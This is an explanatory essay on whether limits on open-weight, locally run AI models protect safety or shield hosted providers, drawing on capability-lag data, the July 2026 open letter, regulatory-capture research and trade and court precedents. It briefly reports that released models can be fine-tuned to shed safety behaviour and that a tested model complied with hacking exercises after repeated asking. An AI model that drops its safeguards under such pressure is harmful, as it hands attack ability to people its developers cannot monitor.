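# Telling genuine safety limits on locally run AI models from protection for hosted providers

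## What does it mean to restrict locally run models?

A locally run AI model works on a computer that its user owns or controls, from a file the user has downloaded. Most people instead use AI through a website or app, while a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs the model on its own servers. Since about 2023, several companies have also published capable models for anyone to download, and governments, researchers and some AI companies have asked whether the strongest of these are too dangerous to release this way. Proposals range from banning the publication of such models to regulating who may host or buy them. Critics answer that the limits mainly protect companies that sell access to hosted models, which lose customers when a cheap alternative is nearly as good. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer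 of 2026. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, so it is not neutral in this debate.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. During inference, when somebody uses the model, a computer runs the user's text through the weights and produces a reply one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often only part of a word. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of further training on a small set of chosen examples, which shifts the weights a little and changes the model's behaviour. The same model could be fine-tuned to write in a hospital's record format or to stop refusing dangerous requests.

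With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights and processes every prompt on its own machines, so it can read or refuse prompts, close accounts, or change the model overnight. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model and modify it. An open-weight model isn't necessarily open source. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Nor does an open-weight model have to run locally. Independent data centres, which Hegghammer (2026) calls neoclouds in *Are local LLMs worth it?*, now serve large open-weight models over the internet for a fee. A neocloud can see its customers' prompts, but the model's developer cannot.

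*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of what changes when weights go public, and lists five properties. The first is broader access. A developer can attach conditions to a download, such as a minimum age, but has little power to check them, and the remaining barriers are expertise and the price of a computer. The second is greater customizability. Users can fine-tune the model, compress it, cut parts out of it or train away its safety behaviour. (Hosted models have a milder version of this problem when their providers let customers fine-tune them.) The third is local inference, which lets users keep sensitive data on their own premises. This matters to hospitals and banks, and Hegghammer, an academic, wanted local inference for processing jihadi propaganda.

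The safety argument depends mostly on the last two properties. A developer cannot take back a released model. It can stop further downloads from its own site, but people keep their existing copies and can share them through peer-to-peer networks. The developer also cannot monitor use, because by default it cannot see what happens on other people's machines. Kapoor and colleagues add a qualification relevant to regulation, which is that a dedicated hosting company knows which models its customers run, so some monitoring is possible there but not on private computers.

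Several of the paper's authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, which all had an interest in open release. But the UK government's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, gives nearly the same list of lost controls in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. When the institute's testers ran DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on hacking exercises, it occasionally refused, but it complied after they asked again a few times.

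### What runs where

Memory is the main limit on running a model locally. All the weights have to fit in it, and the speed at which the computer can read them largely determines how fast the model generates text. Quantization, a form of compression, helps a great deal by storing each weight in fewer bits, though it lowers quality somewhat. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes at four bits each.

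At the low end, TWiT's *Why Your Laptop Runs AI So Slowly* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3.5 9B, a nine-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a MacBook Air with 16 gigabytes of memory. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the laptop produced about 13 tokens a second, a readable pace. With reasoning on, it took 89.6 seconds to begin answering a question about a torque wrench, and it was still running after half an hour on a harder scheduling question.

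An expensive laptop does far better. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best model that would run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, the most Apple offered throughout the period. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark, that model scored 10 in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The hardware barely changed, so almost all of the gain came from better models and better compression. The scores come from full-precision hosted copies, and the compressed version on a laptop usually loses one to three points or slightly more. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a new class of PCs for local AI whose best versions also have 128 gigabytes.

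No laptop can run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, making it almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Its file is 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. Hegghammer estimates that a private machine able to run a model of this class would cost £30,000 to £40,000. Few households would spend that, but for a company it is an ordinary purchase. So "locally run" covers both a student's laptop and a bank's server room, and a rule written for one may affect the other quite differently.

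### How far behind the hosted models

Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, and researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago a hosted model first reached the same score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) calculated the gap as of 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the date of the calculation. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew each day after that. Raschka counts only models the public can use, and the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

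Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, a gap about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months from data on how long a task an AI agent can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. This difference doesn't by itself prove that open-weight developers train on test questions, but leaked questions are an obvious possible cause, and the public benchmarks probably understate the gap slightly.

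For safety rules, the overall average lag matters less than the lag in dangerous skills, and the best evidence on dangerous skills concerns hacking. AISI gave GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, 70 short exercises in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. AISI also tested whether it could carry out a long attack by itself on simulated company networks, where it got as far as a hosted model released a little under seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

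The estimate applied only to the time it was made. In April 2026, two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI's comparison could not show how soon open-weight models would follow. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and the US government's AI standards centre, gives a partial answer. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber skills. The gap currently seems to be about half a year. AISI describes it as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best hosted models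 to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities circulate without safeguards.

Models that fit on consumer hardware are further behind, and there is less evidence about them. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best of six to twelve months before. It warned that the real lag might be longer because developers often tune small models to specific benchmarks. Epoch's 2026 index allows a rough update. A hosted version of Alibaba's 35-billion-weight Qwen 3.5, from February 2026, scores 144.9 on it. A newer model of the same size takes up about 19 gigabytes when compressed, which a good home computer can easily handle. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. The margin of error on its score is wide (141 to 151), so the lag can't be estimated more precisely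 than "about a year".

Everyday experience suggests that a year may be generous for some kinds of work. Hegghammer runs a 27-billion-weight model on two second-hand graphics cards. He rates it above any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and estimates that it could do 70 per cent of the jobs he gives to AI agents. But he found that the gap widened in late 2025, once models had to use tools and carry out long tasks, and he doesn't trust the local model with urgent, important work.

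### What a restriction can act on

Here, a restriction means a limit imposed on others, so a company that keeps its own weights private is not restricting anyone. Proposals differ first of all in whom they bind.

| What the rule acts on | What such a rule might look like | Who has to obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | A developer needs a licence before releasing a model above a set level of ability | Developers |
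| Hosting someone else's weights | Data centres may not serve models on a list | Cloud and hosting companies |
| Downloading or using weights | Running a listed model is an offence | Every user |
| Hardware | Sellers must register buyers of machines that can run very large models | Makers, sellers and buyers of computers |
| Training techniques | Nobody may train a model on a rival model's outputs without permission | Developers and people who fine-tune |
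| Government procurement | Public agencies may use only approved models | Agencies and their contractors |

The five properties explain much of how these rules would work. A rule on publishing has to apply before release, because released copies cannot be recalled, and it binds only developers within the government's reach. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a Western licensing law could remove Western open-weight models and leave the Chinese ones in circulation. A rule on hosting is easier to enforce because hosts know which models they serve. It would mainly affect people and small firms that rent access to large models because they cannot justify buying a £30,000 machine, and some of them would presumably move to a hosted closed model. Because of the monitoring problem, a law-abiding company would comply with a rule on use, but a criminal could keep running a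 copy undetected on a private machine.

Hardware rules could reach very large models but would do little about small ones, which run on ordinary computers. Rules on training techniques call for closer scrutiny of who proposes them. For example, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps open-weight developers catch up with the companies whose models they copy, and those companies sell hosted access. Banning it might slow the spread of dangerous abilities, and would certainly protect those companies' investment. Procurement rules do not bind private users, though a large enough government can shape a market by what it refuses to buy.

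A law can discourage developers from publishing model weights without mentioning publication. Under downstream liability, for example, the developer of any AI model must pay for the damage anyone does with it, including with modified copies. This rule treats every developer alike and forbids nothing. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, each of which would lead to $200 million of damage a year if nobody intervened. The first company hosts its model, so it can monitor use and close suspicious accounts. If this prevents three quarters of the harm, the company pays the remaining $50 million out of subscription income. If the second company published its weights, it could do neither, and users could remove any safeguards it had built in. It would owe the full $200 million every year for as long as copies circulated, and would earn nothing from the downloads. Its directors would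 therefore keep the weights private, even though the law doesn't forbid publishing them.

The figures are invented, and the outcome isn't necessarily unjust. If the damage is real, someone has to bear it, and a law that leaves it with the victims in effect subsidizes the publisher. Developers could still publish if the law capped damages, made them pay only when they had been careless, or didn't hold them responsible for other people's modifications. The imagined law works as a ban because a developer who publishes weights has no way to comply, however careful it is.

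The money at stake is large. Hegghammer uses open-weight models through neoclouds at a tenth to a twentieth of the price of the flagship hosted models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annual revenue. The danger is also real, because once the weights of a model that can attack computer networks are released, they stay available to attackers permanently. A law that kept such a model off the internet would reduce that danger, but it would also protect sellers of hosted models from a much cheaper competitor. The question for any proposed restriction is how much it would reduce the danger and how much it would protect those sellers.

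## Who gains from a restriction, and does motive settle anything?

Hosted providers' commercial interest in limits on open-weight models is a reason to be suspicious of their safety arguments, but it does not settle whether a particular limit is worth having. Economists have studied for more than fifty years how rules can enrich the firms they regulate, and their work gives good grounds for that suspicion. Critics of the limits often go further and treat the commercial interest as a reason to dismiss the safety arguments.

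### How a safety rule can protect a company

In 1971 the economist George Stigler proposed that industries acquire regulation and that it is generally "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States could defend the limits by pointing to damaged roads, but the limits also protected railways from a new competitor. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks and in states where railway journeys were too long for trucks to compete.

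Economists call this regulatory capture, which sometimes involves bribery but doesn't require it. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Federal investigators found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from oil companies. The oil companies wanted weak supervision of themselves, but critics accuse the AI companies of seeking strict supervision of somebody else, as the railways did.

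When a restriction favours large companies, the usual mechanism is a fixed cost. Suppose a government requires every company that releases a model to carry out tests and paperwork costing $5 million a year. For a company with sales of $5 billion and a 20 per cent profit margin, annual profit would fall from $1 billion to $995 million. A company with sales of $10 million and the same margin would go from a $2 million profit to a $3 million loss, and would have to close, find a buyer or stop releasing models.

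The large company has paid $5 million but may gain much more. Winning all the small company's customers would bring it only about $2 million in profit. But if the loss of cheap rivals let it keep its prices 1 per cent higher without losing customers, it would earn another $50 million a year. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its competitors more.

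The politics also favours the large company. Dickinson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises far more easily than a large group whose members each have little. If the extra $50 million comes from ten million customers, each pays $5 a year, and hardly any of them will lobby a legislator over that amount.

The example has limits, because a company that spends $1 billion training a model won't give up over a $5 million test. The fixed cost is hardest on universities, start-ups that fine-tune other people's models, and developers who publish weights and earn nothing from the downloads. A government could exempt small firms, but that would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model.

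People who gain from a restriction usually have allies who support it on principle. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited from a day without legal competition. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the idea to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists. But in AI one company can hold both roles, since its head may sincerely fear what people will do with published weights and also lose customers to them.

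### What open weights do to prices

A company that keeps a model's weights private decides who may sell the model and at what price, whereas independent hosts compete to sell an open-weight model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares the two using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many competing providers. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five companies sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

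In the summer of 2025, the average price per million tokens, weighted by use, was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight ones. Competition between hosts explains some of that gap, but probably not all. Among open-weight models, the correlation between the number of hosts and the price was only −0.23, and their hosts have no training costs to recover.

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could save $24.8 billion a year by switching to open-weight models. For every hosted model in every week of the summer, they looked for an open-weight model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. Moving all the hosted model's traffic to that alternative, where one existed, would have cut spending by 57 to 80 per cent, depending on the method. They then applied the median, about 71 per cent, to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025. Their data come from OpenRouter, which handles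 roughly 1 per cent of that market and whose customers have chosen a service designed for switching, so they are weak evidence for the market as a whole. As Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, the estimate also leaves out the cost of moving to a new model. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open software.

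The $24.8 billion is money that customers could have saved but didn't. A smaller figure from the same study is more useful for judging a restriction. Nagle and Yue calculated that users of open-weight models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more in 2025 if those models had not existed and they had bought the cheapest hosted model of equal quality. This excludes any effect on the price of hosted models. Nagle and Yue think open-weight competition probably holds those prices down, but they didn't measure by how much. If it held them down by even 5 per cent, customers would save about $1.8 billion a year, which is more than the direct savings.

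Both figures are probably too low for 2026. Open-weight models handled about 20 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in Nagle and Yue's data. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the venture investor Tunguz, includes a later snapshot in which they handled 69.1 per cent of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed. Token share overstates the shift in revenue because open-weight tokens are so cheap. At the average prices of 2025, a 69 per cent share of tokens would bring in a little over a fifth of revenue, which is still about five times the 4 per cent that Nagle and Yue recorded.

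### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

These stakes became public in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Trump administration considered responses that included sanctions on Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, a group of companies brought together by Nvidia published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

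The signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training one, create competition at every level of the industry, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They accept that open weights bring "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of a model on release and can hardly trace modified copies. But they oppose prohibition and claim that openness helps defenders find and fix weaknesses. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, which several of the signatories sell.

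OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the first list of 25 companies. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had described the two labs as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, so by Monday Anthropic was the only one of the three that had not. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, had already said that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* quotes his later comment about Anthropic that "they won't stop until they kneecap open source". It also reports that another investor, Bill Gurley, said open weights compete with the company's economic strategy.

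Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied late on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. Whether anybody publishes the weights makes no difference to that danger. His second fear is misuse in cyber or biological attacks, and he thinks open-weight models may be riskier there because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wrote that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition" and that this had never been his goal.

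Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on selling chips to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also rejected the signatories' claim that openness necessarily favours defenders.

Two days later the technology blog Techdirt published a sharp response, Masnick (2026), *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Masnick argued that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also warned that mandatory testing could become an expensive box-ticking exercise that only the largest companies can afford, which is the fixed-cost problem again.

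Masnick's point about distillation works against the misuse argument, but Amodei had defended the crackdown mainly on other grounds. Amodei says distillation lets China build better models than its chip supply would otherwise allow. Testing before release would do nothing about a model that a government trains in secret for its army. Masnick's objection therefore doesn't refute Amodei's case, but it does show that his case depends on military rivalry with China.

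### Who stood where

The copy of the letter on Microsoft's website lists well over 200 organisations. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that how a company makes its money helps predict its position, and the list largely fits that pattern.

| Group | Main commercial interest | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, such as Nvidia and AMD | More models in use means more buyers of chips | Signed |
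| Hosts, such as Together AI and CoreWeave | They can sell models they did not pay to train | Signed |
| Application firms, such as Replit and Perplexity | Cheaper models and more choice of supplier | Signed |
| Large clouds, such as Amazon and Microsoft | They sell access to both kinds of model | Signed |
| Labs that mostly sell hosted models | Limits would reduce pressure on their prices | OpenAI and Google signed late; Anthropic did not sign |
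| Ordinary users and possible victims of attacks | Low prices and protection from harm | No organised voice |

Some interests are less obvious. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips, so users of open-weight models could one day become Nvidia's main customers. She suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A Replit executive told her that Chinese models could apply "some price pressure", which he would welcome.

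Amazon signed the open-weights letter even though, as State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) pointed out, it is Anthropic's largest investor. It is also not certain that limits would enrich the labs. Axios raised the possibility that they would make AI more expensive and slow its adoption, which could squeeze the labs' margins too.

### What research on capture has found

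Academic studies of AI policy give less support to the idea that safety rules act as a commercial barrier than the July argument might suggest. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By this definition, a rule that companies lobbied for is not capture if it serves the public, however much the companies gain.

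Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, excluding anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews discussed companies using rules against competitors, and in two of those the expert doubted it. One said that AI companies had not yet made commercial successes of their products, which is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a fair point about the largest models. Wei and colleagues also noted that companies' accusations of capture often seem to serve the accuser. One of their examples was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which signed the July letter two years later.

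*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of capture in 100 news articles, most of them Reuters reports published around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to ignoring existing law, and counts 249 instances. About half the articles also contained a justification for the companies' conduct. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, which appeared in 15. All 11 recurring justifications favoured fewer, later or voluntary rules.

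The count is rough. Two researchers labelled each of the 100 articles independently, and for 35 of them their labels had no mechanism in common before they discussed the articles and agreed on labels. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Their sample also ends before open-weight models became a serious commercial threat to the labs.

In a third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 American consultations about AI. Business commenters supplied less evidence than other groups did in comments of the same length, which gives little support to the theory that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material. The finding covers only the public part of lobbying, because private meetings leave no such record.

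Consistent with these studies, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than pressed for new barriers. An AI company that asks for stricter rules is therefore doing something fairly unusual for its industry. It may be sincere, or it may have noticed that the rules would now hurt its rivals more than itself, and none of this research can establish which is true.

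### What motive can and cannot show

In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the AI summit in Paris that when a large incumbent wants safety regulation, we should ask whether it is "for the benefit of our people" or for the incumbent's (quoted in Harrison, 2025, *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*). A legislator can investigate that without knowing anyone's motives, because it concerns what the rule does. A rule that would prevent a hundred serious attacks a year would prevent just as many if its sponsor were greedy. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for a related warning, that a match between a rule and one group's wishes doesn't by itself prove regulatory capture.

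Motive also does not favor either side. If a financial interest disqualified an argument, it would disqualify both Amodei's post and the letter, whose signatories include the largest seller of AI chips. The letter's long list of signatures adds little, since 200 companies that profit from open weights do not provide 200 independent judgements about risk.

Sincerity is hard to detect. The evidence about open-weight models hardly changed between Friday 24 July and the following Monday, yet OpenAI and Google changed their public positions. Amodei's position has stayed the same for years, which suggests that he means it. But people who think publishing weights is dangerous tend to found or join companies that don't publish them, so his beliefs could have shaped his business or been shaped by it.

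Checking whether a company's arguments are consistent is a little more revealing. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, and the company switched both off worldwide. It objected that other companies' models already offered the capability that worried officials, which is the same argument that defenders of open weights use. The Next Web, which drew the comparison, also gave Anthropic's best answer, that it had asked to keep selling a hosted model, not to publish the weights. That answer is coherent, though it also serves Anthropic's interests.

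Motive does affect how far a listener should trust a claim. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that releasing a certain model would be seriously dangerous. A lab that sells hosted models warns against the release. It would do so nine times in ten if the danger were real and six times in ten if it weren't, because it benefits from a restriction either way. By Bayes' rule, the warning should raise the legislator's estimate only to about 27 per cent. If the warning came instead from a chip maker that would profit from the release, the estimate should rise to about 79 per cent, assuming the chip maker would warn perhaps three times in ten if the danger were real and once in fifty if it weren't. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an interested party needs evidence that outsiders can check, while a warning against the speaker's own interest carries weight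 by itself.

Both July documents contain admissions of this kind. The signatories, who gain from open weights, concede that the weights cannot be recalled once released. Amodei, whose company would gain from a ban on Chinese models, concedes that such a ban would protect American firms and do nothing about attackers. A concession can be an easy way to sound reasonable, but these two deserve more trust than the same writers' claims that favour their own businesses.

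Another useful test is whether a rule would burden its own backers. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic's own models, and Axios reported that the company endorsed a demanding Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months and public reports, with lawsuits and fines for companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker bill without those provisions. A crackdown on distillation, by contrast, would place almost no burden on Anthropic and would protect its main product, so its case for that measure needs much stronger independent support. Chip controls fall mostly on Nvidia, which organised the letter. The signatories have a similar problem, because they would keep the income from open weights while victims would bear the losses from any attack, and the letter does not offer to compensate them.

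A company's support for a restriction can be misleading even when the restriction costs it money. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. In the worked example, the large company pays $5 million and gains $50 million, so its willingness to pay is what one would expect of a company buying protection. A legislator can usefully compare what a backer would pay with what it would gain if its rivals left the market, and can estimate both from prices and market shares without judging the backer's sincerity.

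## How do courts and trade bodies detect protection disguised as safety?

Governments were protecting local sellers in the name of health and safety long before anyone published an AI model's weights, and judges have had to separate real safety rules from protection in cases about tyres, fruit and coffins. They look mostly at what a rule does, what evidence supports it, whom it exempts and what else the government could have done, and they rarely try to establish what legislators privately wanted.

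### Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres

Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are worn tyres with a new outer layer. They wear out sooner than new tyres, and Brazil argued that they added to its heaps of waste tyres. Such heaps can catch fire, and mosquitoes that carry dengue and malaria breed in them. The ban also freed Brazilian retreading companies from European competition, and the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, challenged it at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

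GATT, the WTO's main treaty on goods, generally forbids import bans. Article XX makes exceptions, including one for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". A government that relies on this exception must also satisfy the article's opening clause, which forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries and any "disguised restriction on international trade". The WTO Appellate Body, then the highest trade tribunal, ruled on Brazil's ban in December 2007.

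The tribunal first asked whether the ban was necessary, weighing the importance of its aim and its contribution to that aim against the damage to trade. Because no measure restricts trade more than an import ban, the contribution had to be material. Europe objected that Brazil had never quantified the waste the ban would avoid, but the tribunal accepted reasoning without a figure, provided that evidence supported each step. The reasoning was that buyers would switch to new tyres, which last longer, or to tyres retreaded in Brazil from worn Brazilian ones, which Brazilian firms had the capacity to make.

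Europe then had to name milder alternatives, and Brazil could rebut each one by showing that it would protect people less or was not realistically available. Landfills and stockpiles carried the same risks as the existing heaps. Incinerators gave off toxic fumes, and recycling cost too much to handle enough tyres. Brazil already ran collection schemes alongside the ban. The tribunal concluded that the ban was necessary.

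Brazil lost anyway, because the ban had two gaps. After a tribunal of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, ruled in Uruguay's favour, Brazil let in some retreaded tyres from Mercosur countries. Brazilian courts had also issued injunctions that let local firms import worn tyres and retread them, so worn European tyres could enter Brazil if they were retreaded there. The WTO Appellate Body looked mainly at the reasons for this unequal treatment, rejecting the original panel's view that the gaps mattered only if enough tyres came through to undermine the ban. It found the discrimination arbitrary because obeying a tribunal or a court, though rational, has no connection with preventing dengue.

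Europe didn't have to prove that Brazil was insincere. By the time of the appeal, it no longer disputed that Brazil had adopted the ban to protect health. The Appellate Body also overturned the panel's finding of a disguised restriction, because that finding rested on the same argument about quantities. A rule can have a genuine aim, and even be necessary, while its exemptions give local firms an advantage that the aim doesn't justify. Brazil could have complied by removing the exemptions and keeping the ban.

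### Acting before the evidence is in

The SPS Agreement, a separate WTO agreement on food safety and on animal and plant diseases, is stricter about evidence. Governments must base their measures on a risk assessment, and a measure may not be "maintained without sufficient scientific evidence" (WTO, 2021). Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones failed this test in 1998 because Europe's studies did not support it.

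Article 5.7 applies when there is too little evidence for a proper assessment. Lang (2008), following the Appellate Body's wording, describes it as an exemption from the normal duty. A training course from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development agency, divides it into four conditions: the relevant evidence must be insufficient, and the government must use the information available, look for more, and review the measure within a reasonable time.

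Japan failed on the last two. It required exporters of apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts to prove separately, for each variety, that fumigation killed the codling moth. Japan defended the requirement as provisional. In 1999 the Appellate Body noted that Japan had not gathered the information it needed to assess the risk and had not reviewed the requirement in the four years since the agreement took effect.

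This seems the most useful trade rule for AI, because evidence about a new model's dangers is nearly always thin. A government could restrict a model on reasonable suspicion, but it would lose that right if it then commissioned no tests. The exemption can also become available again, because the Appellate Body accepted in 2008, in a later round of the hormone dispute, that new findings can make previously adequate evidence insufficient. The jump in hacking ability that British government testers measured in two hosted models in April 2026 would perhaps qualify as such a finding.

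### Caskets and milk

American courts have usually been much more lenient with economic rules. Nathaniel Craigmiles, a minister in Chattanooga, and his partner put about $30,000 into a casket shop that opened in March 1999. According to the trial court in *Craigmiles v. Giles* (E.D. Tenn. 2000), they sold steel caskets for $495 to $985. About four months after it opened, a state board ordered the shop to stop, because Tennessee let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets. A licence took two years of training, and students testified that caskets and urns made up at most 5 per cent of the course at the state's only accredited mortuary school. Funeral directors generally marked up their caskets by 250 to 600 per cent.

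In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), the Sixth Circuit appeal court applied rational basis review, the weakest test in American constitutional law. A law passes if a judge can imagine any legitimate purpose it might serve, even if the government offers no evidence. The court still rejected all three of Tennessee's justifications. Tennessee argued that leaking caskets could spread disease, but its law allowed burial in a homemade casket or in none at all. It argued that licensing protected customers from fraud, but fraud by a shopkeeper was already illegal, and legislators could have applied the funeral trade's other rules to casket shops without requiring a licence. It also pointed out that funeral directors learn to comfort the bereaved, but the court replied that Craigmiles' customers would still need a funeral director for the burial.

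The court took the fact that the legislature had neglected simple, direct remedies as evidence that safety was not the real purpose. That inference is strong when the remedies are obvious, as they were here, but it would be weaker for AI, where experts disagree about whether the alternatives work at all.

American courts disagree about whether protecting a trade from competition is a legitimate purpose for a law. In *Powers v. Harris*, the Tenth Circuit ruled that such protection was itself a legitimate state interest (Agarwall and Ellig). That decision came in 2004, two years after Craigmiles won (*Casket Protectionism*, University of Cincinnati Law Review, 2018). In 2013 the Fifth Circuit sided with Craigmiles in *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille*, a challenge by Benedictine monks to Louisiana's casket rules. A developer's chances of overturning an AI law as pure protection would therefore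 depend partly on where the case was heard. The developer would have a harder time than the monks in any court, because a judge can easily imagine a danger from a model that writes working attack code.

States face a much tougher test when they favour their own sellers over those of other states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court has inferred that states may not discriminate against it. In *Dean Milk v. Madison* (1951), the Court struck down a rule in Madison, Wisconsin, that banned milk from plants more than five miles away and so shut out an Illinois company. The city said it needed to inspect the plants. The Court accepted that aim, but said Madison could have sent inspectors further and charged the dairies for the trip, or relied on federal safety ratings, which the city's own health commissioner had testified would protect consumers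 adequately. The Court found the rule discriminatory even though it also shut out dairies elsewhere in Wisconsin.

The milk test would catch a state law that let only local data centres host open-weight models. It would probably miss the favouritism that critics of AI limits complain about, which divides companies by business model rather than location. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running petrol stations, although nearly all the burden fell on out-of-state companies. The court explained that the commerce clause protects the interstate market, not particular firms. The clause also doesn't restrain Congress.

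### Published code and published weights

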